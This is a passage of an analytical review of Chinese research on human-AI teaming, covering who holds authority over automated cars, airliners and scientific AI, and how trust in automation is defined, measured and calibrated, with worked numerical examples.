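Suppose a worker in an orange vest stands beside the cones and waves. At the first level, the driver and the car both detect a person with a moving arm. At the second, the driver recognises someone with the authority to override the lane markings and takes the wave to mean "move over", while the car's software may treat the worker only as an obstacle to avoid. At the third, the driver is alarmed and wants to change lane, but the car continues as planned. The failure arises at the second level, so developers could train the software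 on road workers' signals and have the car ask the driver when it detects a signal it can't interpret.

This is the least developed of the three models, and Gao and colleagues cite no separate study of it. They also write that the AI, like the person, responds emotionally to the situation, which is a large claim to make without evidence. The claim isn't necessary to explain the roadworks case, where the car only has to work out what the worker wants and act on it.

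### From one car to society

A model of one driver and one car leaves out other people who affect driving, such as those who put out traffic cones. Xu therefore treats driving as an ecosystem of joint cognitive systems with four levels. The first covers the driver and the car. The second adds the road, including other cars, pedestrians and roadside sensors. The third adds the traffic system, with its signals, rules and control centres. The fourth adds the public, carmakers, telecoms companies and government.

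On this view, the failure began before the car arrived, when the contractor closed a lane and approaching cars received no warning. The contractor could broadcast the closure from the site, and cars that had already reached the cones could send a warning to those behind.

Xu also wants operators in a traffic control centre to be able to take over a car remotely when it is out of control. This might help when a car has stopped because its software can't interpret the scene. It would help much less when a car is travelling at 100 kilometres an hour towards cones 150 metres away, because the operator would have little more than five seconds to understand the scene and steer over a network connection.

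Xu and Gao (2024), in *An intelligent sociotechnical systems (iSTS) framework*, look beyond traffic to organisations and society as a whole. They build on sociotechnical theory, which goes back to Eric Trist and Kenneth Bamforth, who in 1951 described the trouble that followed when British coal mines mechanised and broke up the small teams that had dug the coal. The theory's main principle is that organisations should design their technology and their social arrangements together. Xu and Gao extend this principle to machines that learn and act with some independence. People and AI would keep learning from each other once the system is in use, so the organisation would have to keep adjusting its design.

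They use this to propose a hierarchy with four levels. The case would look like this at each:

- **Individual:** People keep final control over the AI they work with. The driver can always override the steering.
- **Organization:** Companies redesign jobs, procedures and training. The carmaker could test every software update on roadworks and teach buyers what the car cannot do.
- **Ecosystem:** Organisations coordinate and agree on ethical standards. Carmakers, map companies and road contractors could settle on one format for reporting closures, and on who is responsible when a report is missing.
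- **Society:** Law, policy and culture set the conditions for everyone else. Legislators could ban product names that make a driver-assistance system sound like a driver.

Gao and colleagues also describe a maturity model for organisations, with five stages called initial, developing, defined, managed and optimising. A carmaker would be at the second stage if it had run a pilot project with drivers but had no standard procedure. The stages closely resemble those of the Capability Maturity Model, which has been used to rate software developers since around 1990.

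These wider models are useful for finding causes that an engineer working on the car might overlook, but less useful for ranking them. Xu rightly argues that research confined to the driver and the car can't guarantee safety across the whole ecosystem. But a carmaker with the budget for one improvement still has to choose between a better display and better cone detection, and none of the models helps with that choice.

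### Do the models predict anything?

Much of the theory is openly borrowed. The main new step is to attribute to the machine the same kind of situation awareness as the person, and then to describe the team with the same loop as its members. This step has a partial precedent in a 2018 model by Chen and colleagues, in which people and AI share Endsley's three levels of situation awareness, with feedback in both directions. Gao and colleagues argue that the 2018 model leaves out the mental models that make such information useful.

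The ideas Xu and Gao borrow do not all fit together easily. Hollnagel and Woods wanted to study what a person and a machine achieve together, and were wary of explaining it through information processing inside each of them. Endsley's theory describes that kind of processing. By putting it inside a joint cognitive system, Xu and Gao give designers parts they can draw and label, but also bring back much of the approach Hollnagel and Woods were trying to avoid.

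The central claim of the joint cognitive system is that performance depends on how well the person and the AI work together, not just on how good each is. This is hard to test because any poor result can be attributed to poor cooperation. Xu and Gao also make a stronger claim, that an effective team performs better than either member alone. In their 2025 chapter, Gao and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), which found that, on average, combinations of people and AI did not outperform the better of the two working alone. The combinations did show gains in creating content, but the gains were less pronounced in decision tasks, a category that includes deciding whether to leave a lane.

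This doesn't refute Xu and Gao, since many of the systems in those experiments were probably not designed the way Xu and Gao recommend. But their claim depends mostly on what "effective" means, and they would need to say in advance which teams count as effective. They call for quantitative models that predict performance, and hope computer scientists will help build them.

The disagreement between their models has been neglected, but it could be tested. If drivers need shared awareness, they should do best with a display of everything the car detects. If compatible views are enough, a display that appears only when the car's plan affects the driver's job should work just as well, and better in heavy traffic because there is less to look at. Researchers could try both displays in a simulator, with the van and the cones, and measure how soon drivers take the wheel. The result might not settle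 the disagreement, because Endsley's own version of shared awareness covers only the information that both members need, and the two sides could still disagree about how much that is.

The group has tested a display that shows drivers what the car perceives and predicts, and found that it affected how much they relied on the automation. This is weaker evidence for the team model than for the display, because Endsley's original theory would predict much the same result. In the English abstract of their review, Gao and colleagues describe their studies of driving, cockpits and trust as "empirically validating" the frameworks. The Chinese abstract, which also appears in the journal version, *迈向以人为中心的人−AI 交互* (高, 赵 and colleagues, 2026), uses *jianyan* (检验), which means "to test" and does not indicate how the tests came out.

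In 2021, Xu and colleagues wrote that the field had neither models of situation awareness for people working with AI nor ways to test them. The team model addressed the first gap, but in 2025 Gao and colleagues wrote that the field still lacked empirically testable theoretical models. They also described the cooperative interface as more of a concept than a design.

For now, the models mainly help organise descriptions. That has some value, since each drew attention to a different part of the roadworks case, but a good engineer could have thought of most of the remedies without them.

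Gao and colleagues also list open questions about the mechanisms: how an AI should adapt from moment to moment to a person's mental state, when control should pass between them, how trust changes over many encounters, and how to share mental workload over a long period. Their methods mostly suit fairly closed settings and have no way to adapt to emergencies, conflicting goals or ethical dilemmas.

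Researchers also have little long-term data, so they cannot properly assess whether people lose skills, become dependent on the AI or grow less satisfied with their work. The driver may watch the car closely in the first week, but after two years without trouble may have stopped watching and be out of practice at steering around obstacles, a change that an afternoon's experiment would not capture.

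Gao and colleagues write that there is almost no cross-cultural research and that existing theories mostly come from particular cultural backgrounds, which they don't name. In their 2025 chapter, they replaced "shared leadership" between people and AI with "shared responsibilities" in one framework, partly because societies differ in how readily they accept shared leadership. They also thought that AI lacks the intentions and ethical judgement a leader needs. The change may be sensible, but they cite no experiment comparing how people in different countries respond to the two ideas when they work with an AI. Such comparisons matter most for the social understanding model, whose second level depends on knowing what a smile or a wave means to the people present.

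## Who decides, the person or the machine?

In the models from Zhejiang University, a driver and a car share awareness, control and even responsibility, but the driver has the final say. The models follow the rule of final human authority, under which a person has the final say over an AI system's important decisions. Chinese researchers who write about dividing authority mostly accept some version of this rule, but they disagree about how much a machine may decide before it has to ask a person, and about why a person should have the final say at all.

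### Which decisions are important?

In their 2025 chapter, Gao and colleagues sort AI agents into six levels of ability. L0 is a tool without AI, and L1 follows fixed rules. L2 can reason and decide, L3 adds memory and reflection, and L4 can also learn on its own. L5 adds a personality and the ability to cooperate with other agents. Authority doesn't rise with ability on this scale. Even an L5 agent may only adjust its "operational goals", while people define the fundamental goals and make the critical decisions.

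Operational goals can be hard to tell from fundamental ones. Suppose an AI system is helping to fly an airliner from Beijing to Guangzhou. Climbing to avoid turbulence is clearly operational, and choosing Guangzhou as the destination is clearly fundamental. If a passenger falls ill, landing early at Wuhan could be either. Gao and colleagues also describe the highest form of collaboration as one in which people and AI share authority and decide jointly over long periods. This is consistent with final human authority only if the shared authority excludes critical decisions, so it also requires separating operational goals from fundamental ones.

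*An HCAI Methodological Framework (HCAI-MF)* (2023) calls for people to lead and control the system "especially in critical situations". The rule matters most in these situations, but people often have the least time to apply it then.

The rule is easy to follow with a chatbot, because the user reads the answer before acting on it. *Human–AI collaboration*, a study of the trade-off between how well human–AI teams perform and what people prefer, contrasts this with agents that act independently. On a software project, for instance, the agent could finish some tasks while the person works on others. Working in parallel saves time, but a person who insisted on approving every step would lose much of that time.

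Scientists face the same choice. Xinhua (2026), the state news agency, reported in *从“工具”到“搭档”* (*From "tool" to "partner"*) that many experts at an August 2026 conference in Beijing expected AI to take the lead in carrying out research while the scientific community keeps the final judgement. Li Guojie, who sorted safety problems by what developers can prove, supported leaving that judgement to scientists, arguing that even a system that learned to revise its own goals could not settle from the inside whether its standards are legitimate, which results matter to science or who answers for the risks.

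This is a good argument for giving people the final judgement, but it doesn't show that they can exercise it. Xinhua also reports that Google DeepMind used AI to predict 2.2 million new crystals, 380,000 of them stable, and that experiments have confirmed fewer than 0.2 per cent of the predictions. Scientists may have the authority to judge every crystal, but they will never test most of them. If an AI system also ranks which ones to test first, its ranking largely determines which crystals they judge.

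### Human-machine fusion

A second group of researchers, mostly computer scientists and engineers, writes about "human-machine fusion" or "hybrid intelligence", which means combining people and AI so closely that they make better decisions together. *Human–Machine Hybrid Augmented Intelligence* (2026), from Xi'an Jiaotong and Zhejiang Universities, divides such systems into those with a person in the loop and those inspired by the brain. It defines the combination as "stronger than human or machine alone", which makes the hoped-for result part of the definition. But the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, people and AI together do not outperform the better of the two alone.

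The case for combining people and machines is that they fail in different ways. Xiong, Fan and colleagues (2022) write in *Challenges of human–machine collaboration in risky decision-making* that people are prone to bias when they judge the possible outcomes of a risky event, while machines cope badly with new and changing situations in which information is missing. But an emergency is often both risky and new, so the person and the machine may both perform at their worst at the same time.

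Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Machine Fusion Intelligent Decision-Making*, give conditions for three ways of deciding. On an airliner they might work like this:

| Who leads | Condition | Possible case |
|---|---|---|
| The person | High uncertainty, open-ended task | There is smoke in the cabin and nobody knows where it comes from |
| The machine | Lower uncertainty | The aircraft holds its height and speed in calm air |
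| Both, as equals | Each is strong where the other is weak | The computer works out the fuel for a detour around a storm, and the pilot judges the storm |

Li and colleagues do not think fusion systems can run on their own where safety is critical, because trust mechanisms are imperfect and there are ethical limits. A person therefore still supervises in a "machine-led" cockpit.

The conditions are sensible, but someone has to assess the uncertainty, and the machine may be the wrong one to do it. The car that accelerated towards the roadworks detected clear white lines and an empty lane, so it estimated that uncertainty was low. If it had used that estimate to choose who leads, it would have put itself in charge when the driver needed to be. Gao and colleagues describe a kind of human-in-the-loop system in which people step in when the AI has low confidence in its output. This has the same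 problem, because people are not prompted to step in when the AI is confident but wrong.

An equal partnership also needs a rule for disagreements, such as when the computer's route passes the storm on the left and the pilot prefers the right. The human-centred school does have a rule, which is that the pilot decides, although the pilot may be wrong.

The business news outlet Yicai (2026) reported in *工程院院士李培根* (*Academician Li Peigen*) that Li, of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, wants the division of labour between people and AI in high-risk settings to become finer, not more aggressive. In Li's view, a mature company knows where a person has to remain responsible, however much its AI does. A finer division could mean splitting a decision into steps. *Will Artificial Intelligence (AI) Completely Replace Humans?* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) bases its model of the division of labour on the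 process of a task. If there were smoke in the cabin, for example, the computer could list the runways within reach and the pilot could choose one.

*Human Tool* (2026) reverses the usual roles by having the AI lead the workflow and call on a person when it needs one, as it would a calculator or a search engine. The researchers compared this system with an ordinary AI assistant that used the same models, interface, time limits and domain tools, so the only difference was whether the system could call on the person. This design is well suited to testing whether such calls improve the work, reduce the person's workload or make the person more engaged. But it tests who coordinates the work, and someone who coordinates badly can still have the right to stop it. A hospital consultant may go wherever the ward's software sends them and still overrule it about a patient.

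### Liu Wei: human, machine and environment

Liu Wei, who directs a human-machine interaction laboratory at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, bases the argument on the nature of intelligence. In *Understanding Human-Machine Intelligence* (2022), Liu claims that AI is logical, that human intelligence need not be, and that the boundary between them is "uncrossable". Liu also treats the person, the machine and the environment as one system. What a pilot notices depends on the instruments and the weather as well as on the pilot, so in Liu's view intelligence comes from the interaction, not from the brain alone.

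Liu writes that, for now, people set the main direction and machines handle the fine detail. In future, machines may also guide some non-critical directions, and people may do some of the rigorous work. The system would still match the machine's results with a human decision about values before settling on an answer.

The 2025 Chinese book *人机环境系统融合智能* (*Human-machine-environment fusion intelligence*) expresses a similar idea with two words made from the same characters. *Jisuan* (计算) is computation, which uses data and rules to establish facts, while *suanji* (算计) is scheming or planning for a purpose, which involves values. Working out whether the fuel will last to Wuhan takes *jisuan*, but deciding whether to delay 200 passengers for the sake of one who is ill takes *suanji*.

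This is a useful way to sort decisions, but less convincing as a limit on what machines can do. Current language models do not work by explicit logic, and they can give a reasonable answer about the sick passenger. Li Guojie's point is more convincing, because someone still has to answer for the decision even if the machine's advice was excellent.

The book's forecast is also hard to reconcile with any fixed boundary. In its four stages, people and computers first do separate tasks and exchange messages, then cooperate, later join through neural interfaces, and finally merge into a single new agent that learns and evolves by itself. No separate person would then remain to make the final decision.

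### An agent that models the user

A 2026 framework in *National Science Review* uses two AI agents. A task agent works on the problem, while a "human-factor agent" models the user. In a cockpit, the task agent might plan a new route while the human-factor agent estimates whether the pilot is busy, tired or confused. If the pilot is busy, the system could save a long explanation for later.

Separating the two makes them easier to check. Developers could compare the human-factor agent's estimates with pilots' self-reports without evaluating the route. The joint cognitive system also monitors the person, but through the interface between the person and the AI.

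The framework evaluates a team on its performance, its mental alignment (roughly, whether the person and the AI understand the task in the same way) and the person's engagement. This is better than measuring performance alone, because a flight can go perfectly while the pilot doesn't understand what the aircraft is doing. An airline that looked only at results would not discover this until something failed.

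The method of combining the three scores can change which team ranks higher. Suppose one team scores 0.9 for performance, 0.9 for engagement and 0.1 for alignment, and another scores 0.6 on each. The first team has the higher average (0.63 against 0.60), but the second has the higher product (0.22 against 0.08). Multiplication is better for a safety measure because a good score on one item then can't hide the fact that a pilot has lost track of the flight.

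The framework's six levels grade the collaboration, whereas Gao and colleagues' levels grade the AI. Grading the collaboration is better suited to the question of authority, because the same software can advise one pilot and overrule another.

A human-factor agent also creates a new problem, because it can let a machine determine whether the pilot or the task agent decides. This happens if the task agent takes over because the human-factor agent estimates that the pilot is too tired to decide. That estimate may be wrong, as readings of mental states from brain signals often are.

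### One pilot and a ground station

Flying an airliner with one pilot would put all this to the test. At present there are two pilots, who check each other's work, and either can land the aircraft if the other collapses. In the arrangement that Xu, Chen and colleagues reviewed in 2021, a ground station supports the single pilot. If one applies final human authority to it, command would go to different people depending on the pilot and the flight:

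| | The flight is normal | Something has gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The pilot is well** | The pilot commands and the ground station keeps watch | The pilot commands, with a ground operator's full attention |
| **The pilot is incapacitated** | A ground operator commands and the automation lands the aircraft | A ground operator commands, with nobody in the cockpit to describe the problem |

The ground station can save an airline money only if each operator covers several flights. Suppose an operator covers 20, and each has a 1 per cent chance of needing full attention in any given hour. If the flights are independent, the chance that two or more need it in the same hour is about 1.7 per cent, or roughly one hour in 60. But one storm can affect many flights together, so they aren't independent. The number of flights per operator therefore determines whether the people on the ground can use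 their authority.

Then a person or a system has to notice that the pilot is incapacitated. Suppose a pilot is incapacitated on one flight in 100,000, and a monitoring system always detects it but also gives a false alarm on one flight in 1,000. In 100,000 flights there would be one real emergency and about 100 false alarms. A system that transferred command at every alarm would nearly always be taking it from a healthy pilot, so it should first prompt the pilot and treat no response as the sign that something is wrong. Garmin's Autoland, which American regulators first certified in 2020, can choose an airport and land certain light aircraft when the pilot no longer responds.

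The radio link to the ground might also fail while the pilot is unconscious. The aircraft would then have to land itself, and people would have authority over it only through what its designers and the airline had decided beforehand, as with an airbag.

The human-centred school's rule that a human should have final authority also leaves open which human. In 2015 the copilot of a Germanwings airliner locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the aircraft into a mountain. A ground station able to overrule the cockpit might prevent such a crash, but an attacker who broke into the link could cause one. Safety and security, both covered by the word *anquan*, conflict here, and the rule can't resolve the conflict because there is a person at each end of the link.

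### Authority without the means to use it

The main objection to final human authority is that a person can formally have it but lack the time, information or skill to use it. At level 5 of the ten-level scale of automation, a computer carries out its suggestion only if a person approves. At level 6, it gives the person a limited time to veto before acting. A ten-second veto window is too short for a ground operator who needs fifteen seconds to understand what the aircraft is about to do. If the operator is looking at another flight and doesn't respond, the aircraft waits at level 5 and acts at level 6, and either could be fatal.

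Gao and colleagues cite Lyons and colleagues (2021), whose work suggests that teams of people and AI respond to unexpected changes more slowly than all-human teams. This is a concern for single-pilot flying, because the pilot would most need a human colleague when something changes unexpectedly.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *迈向人机共生时代* (*Towards an era of human-machine symbiosis*), review the psychology of deciding with machines. They argue that when the machine dominates, people may rely on it too much and the system becomes less safe, while people with absolute control waste what the machine does well. They want the balance of control to change with the task and the person's state, and recommend several remedies for people who struggle with their part in the decision.

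One remedy is transparency, which addresses people's lack of information by showing them how the machine reached its answer. The Zhejiang group found that a display changed how much drivers relied on automation, which suggests that transparency has some effect. It is less clear whether it helps people overrule a bad decision. Zhu and colleagues warn that too much explanation can overload people, and cite experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) in which people estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. Those who could see how the model worked were worse at noticing its big mistakes. Pilots have less time than people estimating apartment prices, so a cockpit display probably needs to show less, and mainly what the aircraft will do next.

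Dynamic allocation, or shifting control as conditions change, is meant to help when people run out of time. The computer could take over routine work when the pilot is busy and return it later. Zhu and colleagues cite research on adaptive automation going back to the 1990s, but also list the lack of such adjustment as a weakness of current systems. Li and colleagues list dynamic task allocation as a direction for future work. The idea is reasonable, but there is still little evidence that it works with modern AI. It can also make matters worse if the pilot doesn't know whether they or the computer is flying.

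To address a lack of skill, Zhu and colleagues recommend training people in what the machine can do and where it fails, but they support this more with argument than with experiments on people taking over from AI. The advice is probably right but incomplete, because knowing that the automation can fail doesn't teach a pilot to land without it. Because of Bainbridge's irony, airlines would have to schedule practice, in simulators or by having pilots fly by hand, and give up some of the efficiency they bought the automation for.

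Zhu and colleagues describe an experiment by Xiong, Wang and Ma (2023) on people's sense of control in risky economic decisions. In one group the person led, and in the other the person and the machine had equal power. People who led made significantly more bold choices and kept taking risks after failing. When power was equal, some of the joint decisions were too cautious. Zhu and colleagues suggest that being in charge makes people feel safer and more confident, and so more willing to gamble. People may also propose fewer gambles when they expect a partner to object.

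This was an economic task, and a pilot with passengers on board may behave quite differently. But if the result holds up, having final authority affects how well people judge, even though that authority is supposed to protect their judgement. Researchers comparing a person's decisions with a machine's would have to test people who are actually in charge, since the same people may choose differently as advisers.

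People also seem to value choosing for its own sake. Zhu and colleagues cite a study by Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues (2017), which found that people delegate too little even when it costs them money. To satisfy this need for control, Zhu and colleagues recommend making people feel more involved in the decision. That might well make them more willing to work with AI, but people can feel in control without being in control. In an experiment by Ellen Langer (1975), office workers who had picked their own lottery ticket asked over four times as much to sell it as those who had been given one, although every ticket had the same chance of winning.

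A cockpit could also make a pilot feel in control by offering many buttons to press and confirmations to give, even if none of them changed what the aircraft did in time to matter. The pilot would then report a strong sense of control on questionnaires. To find out whether the pilot actually has control, researchers would have to make the automation do something wrong in a simulator, without warning, and count how often the pilot stops it in time. Even that test assumes that the pilot's override works.

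## How is trust defined, measured and tested?

A pilot who can override the automation still has to decide when to do so, and that depends partly on how much the pilot trusts it. Trust is a person's attitude towards a system. Human factors researchers distinguish it from reliance, which is what the person does, such as letting a car steer, and from trustworthiness, which is roughly how well the system does its job in given conditions.

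A questionnaire about trust can't replace a record of what drivers do, and neither can replace a test of the car. A driver who distrusts a car's lane-keeping may still use it after a long day, and another who trusts it may switch it off because they enjoy driving, but neither choice shows how well the car keeps its lane.

The most widely used definition comes from the American researchers John Lee and Katrina See (2004). They define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Wang and Liu, in *人机“信任”何以可能?* (*How is "Trust" Between Humans and Machines Possible?*), object to using the word for machines. They argue that what people call trust in AI is functional reliance, based on how well they expect the system to perform. This reliance can turn into a false sense of security because people project feelings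 onto the system and can't see how it works.

This is less of a problem for most human factors researchers, who ask mainly about expected performance, than for Song and Hu (2026). *The dynamics of human trust in AI* divides trust into instrumental trust, which concerns ability, and value trust, which concerns morals. Its sample questionnaire items for value trust include the beliefs that AI will refuse instructions that violate ethical rules and that its advice aims at humanity's long-term wellbeing. Users can often find out whether advice was any good, but they have almost no way to check what it aims at, so a high score on the second item might reflect either good behaviour by the system or effective advertising.

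### Relying on the car at the right times

Trust calibration means matching a person's trust in a system to how reliable the system is in current conditions. In *The More You Know*, Kraus and colleagues (2019) take the idea from a 1987 paper by Bonnie Muir and describe calibrated trust as trust that exactly reflects what the system can do. People who trust a system too much miss its mistakes, and those who trust it too little don't make full use of it. In *Trust in Automation*, a review from Beijing Jiaotong University, Dong and Fang (2021) call trust one of the biggest challenges for safe shared control, because operators have gone from controlling the machine to sharing control with it.

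An invented example shows why "at hand" matters. Suppose a car's software makes the right decision 90 per cent of the time in clear weather and 60 per cent in rain. The driver is right 80 per cent of the time in both, and decisions are split evenly between clear weather and rain.

| Who decides | Clear weather | Rain | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the car | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Always the driver | 80% | 80% | 80% |
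| The car in clear weather, the driver in rain | 90% | 80% | 85% |

A driver who knew only the car's overall figure would never use it, and would lose five percentage points by being sensible.

Real drivers are less consistent, so let *c* be the share of clear-weather decisions they leave to the car and *r* the share in rain. Leaving a decision to the car raises the chance that it is correct by 10 percentage points in clear weather and lowers it by 20 in rain. Half of the decisions are made in each kind of weather, so overall accuracy is 80 + 5*c* − 10*r* per cent. A driver who relies on the car half the time in clear weather and a fifth of the time in rain scores 80.5 per cent.

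Suppose the carmaker adds a friendly voice, and the driver starts relying on the car 80 per cent of the time in clear weather and 50 per cent in rain. Trust and reliance both rise, but accuracy falls to 79 per cent, which is worse than driving without the system. If the carmaker instead added a rain warning, and the driver relied on the car 70 per cent of the time in clear weather and never in rain, average reliance would stay at its original level but accuracy would rise to 83.5 per cent. An experiment that reports only average trust can't show that the voice lowered accuracy and the warning raised it.

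The example makes the system's limits easy for drivers to recognize, because they can see rain. A real system's limits may depend on worn road markings, low sun or a lane closed that morning.

### How trust develops

*自动驾驶车中的人机信任* (*Trust in automated vehicles*; Gao Zaifeng, Li and colleagues, 2021) divides trust in automated cars into four stages. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust. Initial trust is the person's attitude towards a particular system before using it, perhaps formed from an advertisement or a friend's account. Real-time trust changes during the drive, and post-hoc trust is what remains afterwards. At each stage, the characteristics of the driver, the system and the situation all affect trust.

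In their later review, Gao and colleagues add that objective features affect trust through what people perceive. A driver whose car handles worn lane markings poorly, for example, will trust it less only after noticing the problem. This helps explain the three ways of calibrating trust in the 2021 paper (monitoring and correcting it, training drivers and improving the interface), since each gives drivers a chance to learn something they would otherwise miss.

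Two-way trust is the person's trust in the machine together with the machine's estimate of how far it can rely on the person. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *通用人工智能时代的人与AI信任* (*Trust between people and AI in the age of artificial general intelligence*), model the two as equal parties who adjust their behaviour as they see the results. Xie and Zhou (2025), in *新型人机关系下的人机双向信任* (*Two-way trust in the new human-machine relationship*), reviewed 134 papers and proposed a model with three parts, which apply to the person and, with some adjustment, to the machine:

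- **Dispositional trust** exists before the two interact. For people, it includes algorithm aversion, a reluctance to accept advice from algorithms. For machines, it starts as whatever the designers assumed about users.
- **Perceived trust** forms during the interaction. It covers how each side judges the other's behaviour, and also whether each side thinks the other trusts it.
- **Behavioural trust** is what each side then does, such as handing over a task, cooperating or taking advice.

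The second part is the most original. Xie and Zhou base it on workplace research, including a 2008 study by Lau and Lam, which found that employees' performance and attitudes depended more on whether they felt trusted by their boss than on whether they trusted the boss. Xie and Zhou argue that an AI can assess people and act on the result, and that people will take this as a sign of trust or distrust, whether or not the AI really trusts anyone.

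The third part is less helpful because it again treats reliance as trust. By this definition, the tired driver who distrusts the lane-keeping system but uses it anyway shows behavioural trust. Researchers who want to know why the driver used it would still have to separate trust from reliance.

Much of this theory came from abroad. Dong and Fang list six main research groups on trust in automation, five American and one Japanese.

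### Questionnaires, glances and sweat

The simplest way to measure trust is to ask people about it. Xie and Zhou report that a 12-item scale by Jian and colleagues (2000) is widely used after people have worked with an automated system, and that a six-item scale by Merritt and colleagues (2013) measures people's general tendency to trust machines. One study of algorithm aversion asked people whom they would trust more to predict personality traits, on a scale from 0 (a human) to 100 (an algorithm). Questionnaires cost little and measure the attitude itself, but drivers can't fill one in while reacting to a hazard.

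Researchers also measure trust by observing behaviour. Dong and Fang distinguish reliance from compliance. Reliance, in the narrow sense, means giving the automation control or monitoring it less. Compliance means accepting its recommendations or dropping one's own decision in favour of the machine's. Someone can do one without the other. For example, a driver might comply with the system by braking at every warning, but keep watching the road rather than rely on it.

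Eye tracking can measure trust continuously. Most studies find that people who report more trust check the automation less often, though Dong and Fang note that the evidence is mixed. Lower trust may go with higher skin conductance, which rises when people sweat. Researchers have also used brain signals to detect whether people trust a system. Combining several signals works better than using one.

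All of these measures have the same weakness, which is that something other than trust can produce them:

| What researchers observe | How they may read it | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The driver seldom checks the car | High trust | The driver is reading a message |
| The driver is slow to take over | High trust | The driver is half asleep |
| Skin conductance is high | Low trust | Traffic is heavy |
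| The driver accepts a suggestion | High trust | There was no time to think of an alternative |

Researchers build computational models to combine the signals. Dong and Fang divide these into offline models, which designers use to simulate users' trust in a system under development, and online models, which estimate a user's trust during operation so that the automation can adapt. For example, *Research on Driver Trust Prediction based on the Attention-CNN Model* (2025) describes a neural network that predicted drivers' trust with 80.6 per cent accuracy, significantly better than a baseline model. That accuracy would be good enough to compare two displays across many drivers, but less suitable for adapting a car to one driver, because about one prediction in five would be wrong.

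A better network wouldn't remove all the uncertainty, because it would still learn to reproduce whatever its developers used as the correct answer during training. If they used questionnaire responses, even a perfect network would only predict how drivers fill in the questionnaire.

### How a car might score its driver

To measure the machine's side of two-way trust, Xie and Zhou look for systems that already rate people. They suggest that Tesla's safety score, which is based on behaviour such as hard braking, sharp turns and following too closely, could serve as a measure of the car's trust in the driver. They also describe a game by Jorge and colleagues (2024) in which people worked with an AI to search for products in a virtual supermarket. The researchers measured a person's ability by how many products the person found in a given time, benevolence by willingness to cooperate, and integrity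 by how often the person lied to the AI.

In a simple version for a car, the designers might assume that a typical driver handles eight out of ten takeovers well, and the car would count these as ten takeovers already recorded. If a new driver then handled one of the first five well, the total would be nine good takeovers out of fifteen, and the car's estimate would fall from 80 to 60 per cent. The designers' assumption would matter less as the car recorded more takeovers.

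But this driver may be better than the score indicates. Cars tend to hand back control when their systems are uncertain, so they mostly record how drivers perform at the hardest moments. Someone who is right 95 per cent of the time on ordinary roads and 60 per cent of the time in emergencies would get a score near 60. Averaging the estimate over day and night, or over drivers who share a car, would also repeat the mistake in the weather example.

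Xie and Zhou want to use one set of data to measure both a person's trust in a machine and the machine's trust in that person. This would be efficient, but it can make the two harder to separate. For example, a driver might take four seconds to respond to a takeover request. Researchers often interpret a slow response as high trust in the car, but the car's software could count it as evidence that the driver is unreliable. Both could be true, or the driver may just have been tired. The cause matters because an overtrusting driver needs to learn where the car fails, while a tired one needs to stop and rest.

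Researchers can also test a language model's trust in people directly. In an experiment cited by Xie and Zhou, Johnson and Obradovich (2022) had an OpenAI model play a trust game. One player decides how much money to pass to another, the experimenter multiplies that amount, often by three, and the second player decides how much to return. With suitable incentives, the model passed money to people, which the researchers took as a tendency to trust them. Xie and Zhou also suggest having language models fill in trust questionnaires, which would be easy, but a model's answers might have little to do with what it does when a user gives it a doubtful instruction. The game is a better test because it at least requires the model to make a decision.

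### Do better displays improve calibration?

The Zhejiang group's main experiment on calibration, *Trust calibration through perceptual and predictive information of the external context* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2024), builds on the group's team awareness model. Gao Qi and colleagues redesigned a panel inside an automated car to show what the car detected around it and what it predicted would happen next. Drivers adjusted their trust to the risk of the situation only when the panel showed this information, and showing it did not reduce safety. According to the group's later review, the display improved the team's understanding, which let drivers adapt their reliance to conditions such as traffic density.

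Gao Qi and colleagues were right to look at whether trust changed with the situation, not just whether it went up. Such a panel might also have helped in the roadworks case.

However, risk and reliability are different. Dense traffic makes a mistake more dangerous, but the car may drive as well in it as on an empty road, or better than the driver does. A driver who takes over whenever the road looks dangerous might then make driving less safe. To test calibration in the strict sense, researchers would have to vary how often the car makes mistakes independently of how dangerous the road is. Preserving safety is also a weaker result than improving it.

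*Effect of Explanatory Interfaces on Safety and Trust* (2026), another simulator experiment, compared a basic display with one that explained what the car was doing. It involved 64 drivers, covered planned and unplanned takeovers, and measured trust before, during and after the task. The explanatory display did not significantly reduce takeover time.

Explanations could still be useful despite this result. If half of the drivers used each display, the experiment had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. If takeover times had a standard deviation of one second, the experiment could easily have missed a saving of half a second, in which a car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour covers 14 metres. Explanations might also help drivers decide whether to take over, without making them any faster.

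### Time and personality

Most trust experiments last about an hour, but *Understanding trust calibration in automated driving* (Qu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) included a follow-up four months later. In two simulator experiments on takeovers, the researchers measured drivers' trust before, during and after the drive, and again at the follow-up. Trust rose during the short interaction and had dropped by the follow-up, but it was still higher than at the start.

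If the researchers had stopped on the first day, they would have recorded only the rise in trust. The later drop is hard to interpret. It may reflect fading enthusiasm rather than learning where a system fails. Someone who drives an automated car to work every day for four months gets more evidence about it and might end up trusting it more, perhaps too much.

Qu and colleagues also studied the design of the takeover warning, drivers' general tendency to trust, and their neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and negative emotion). The Zhejiang group has also considered personality. Gao and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues, which found that personality affects dispositional trust and trust based on experience in different ways. If so, a questionnaire given before the first drive could identify people who begin with too much trust, but it might not reliably predict who will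 still trust too much a month later.

In *From Initial to Situational Automation Trust*, Tang, Lu and You (2026) followed 30 young men from their initial trust in automation to their trust in particular situations. The men drove in a simulator by hand, with partial automation they had to monitor, and with full automation. The researchers tracked the men's gaze and pupil size, and gave them questionnaires on personality and trust in other people.

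Comparing the levels within one simulator is a sensible design, but the sample is small for studying personality. With 30 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.36 to be statistically significant. Testing five independent traits against one trust score would also give a 23 per cent chance of at least one false positive, unless the researchers corrected for the number of tests. *Trust in machines* (Zhu, Hua and colleagues, 2025) widens the question to several ways of interacting with machines, which matters now that developers also give machines personalities.

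### Forgiving an AI

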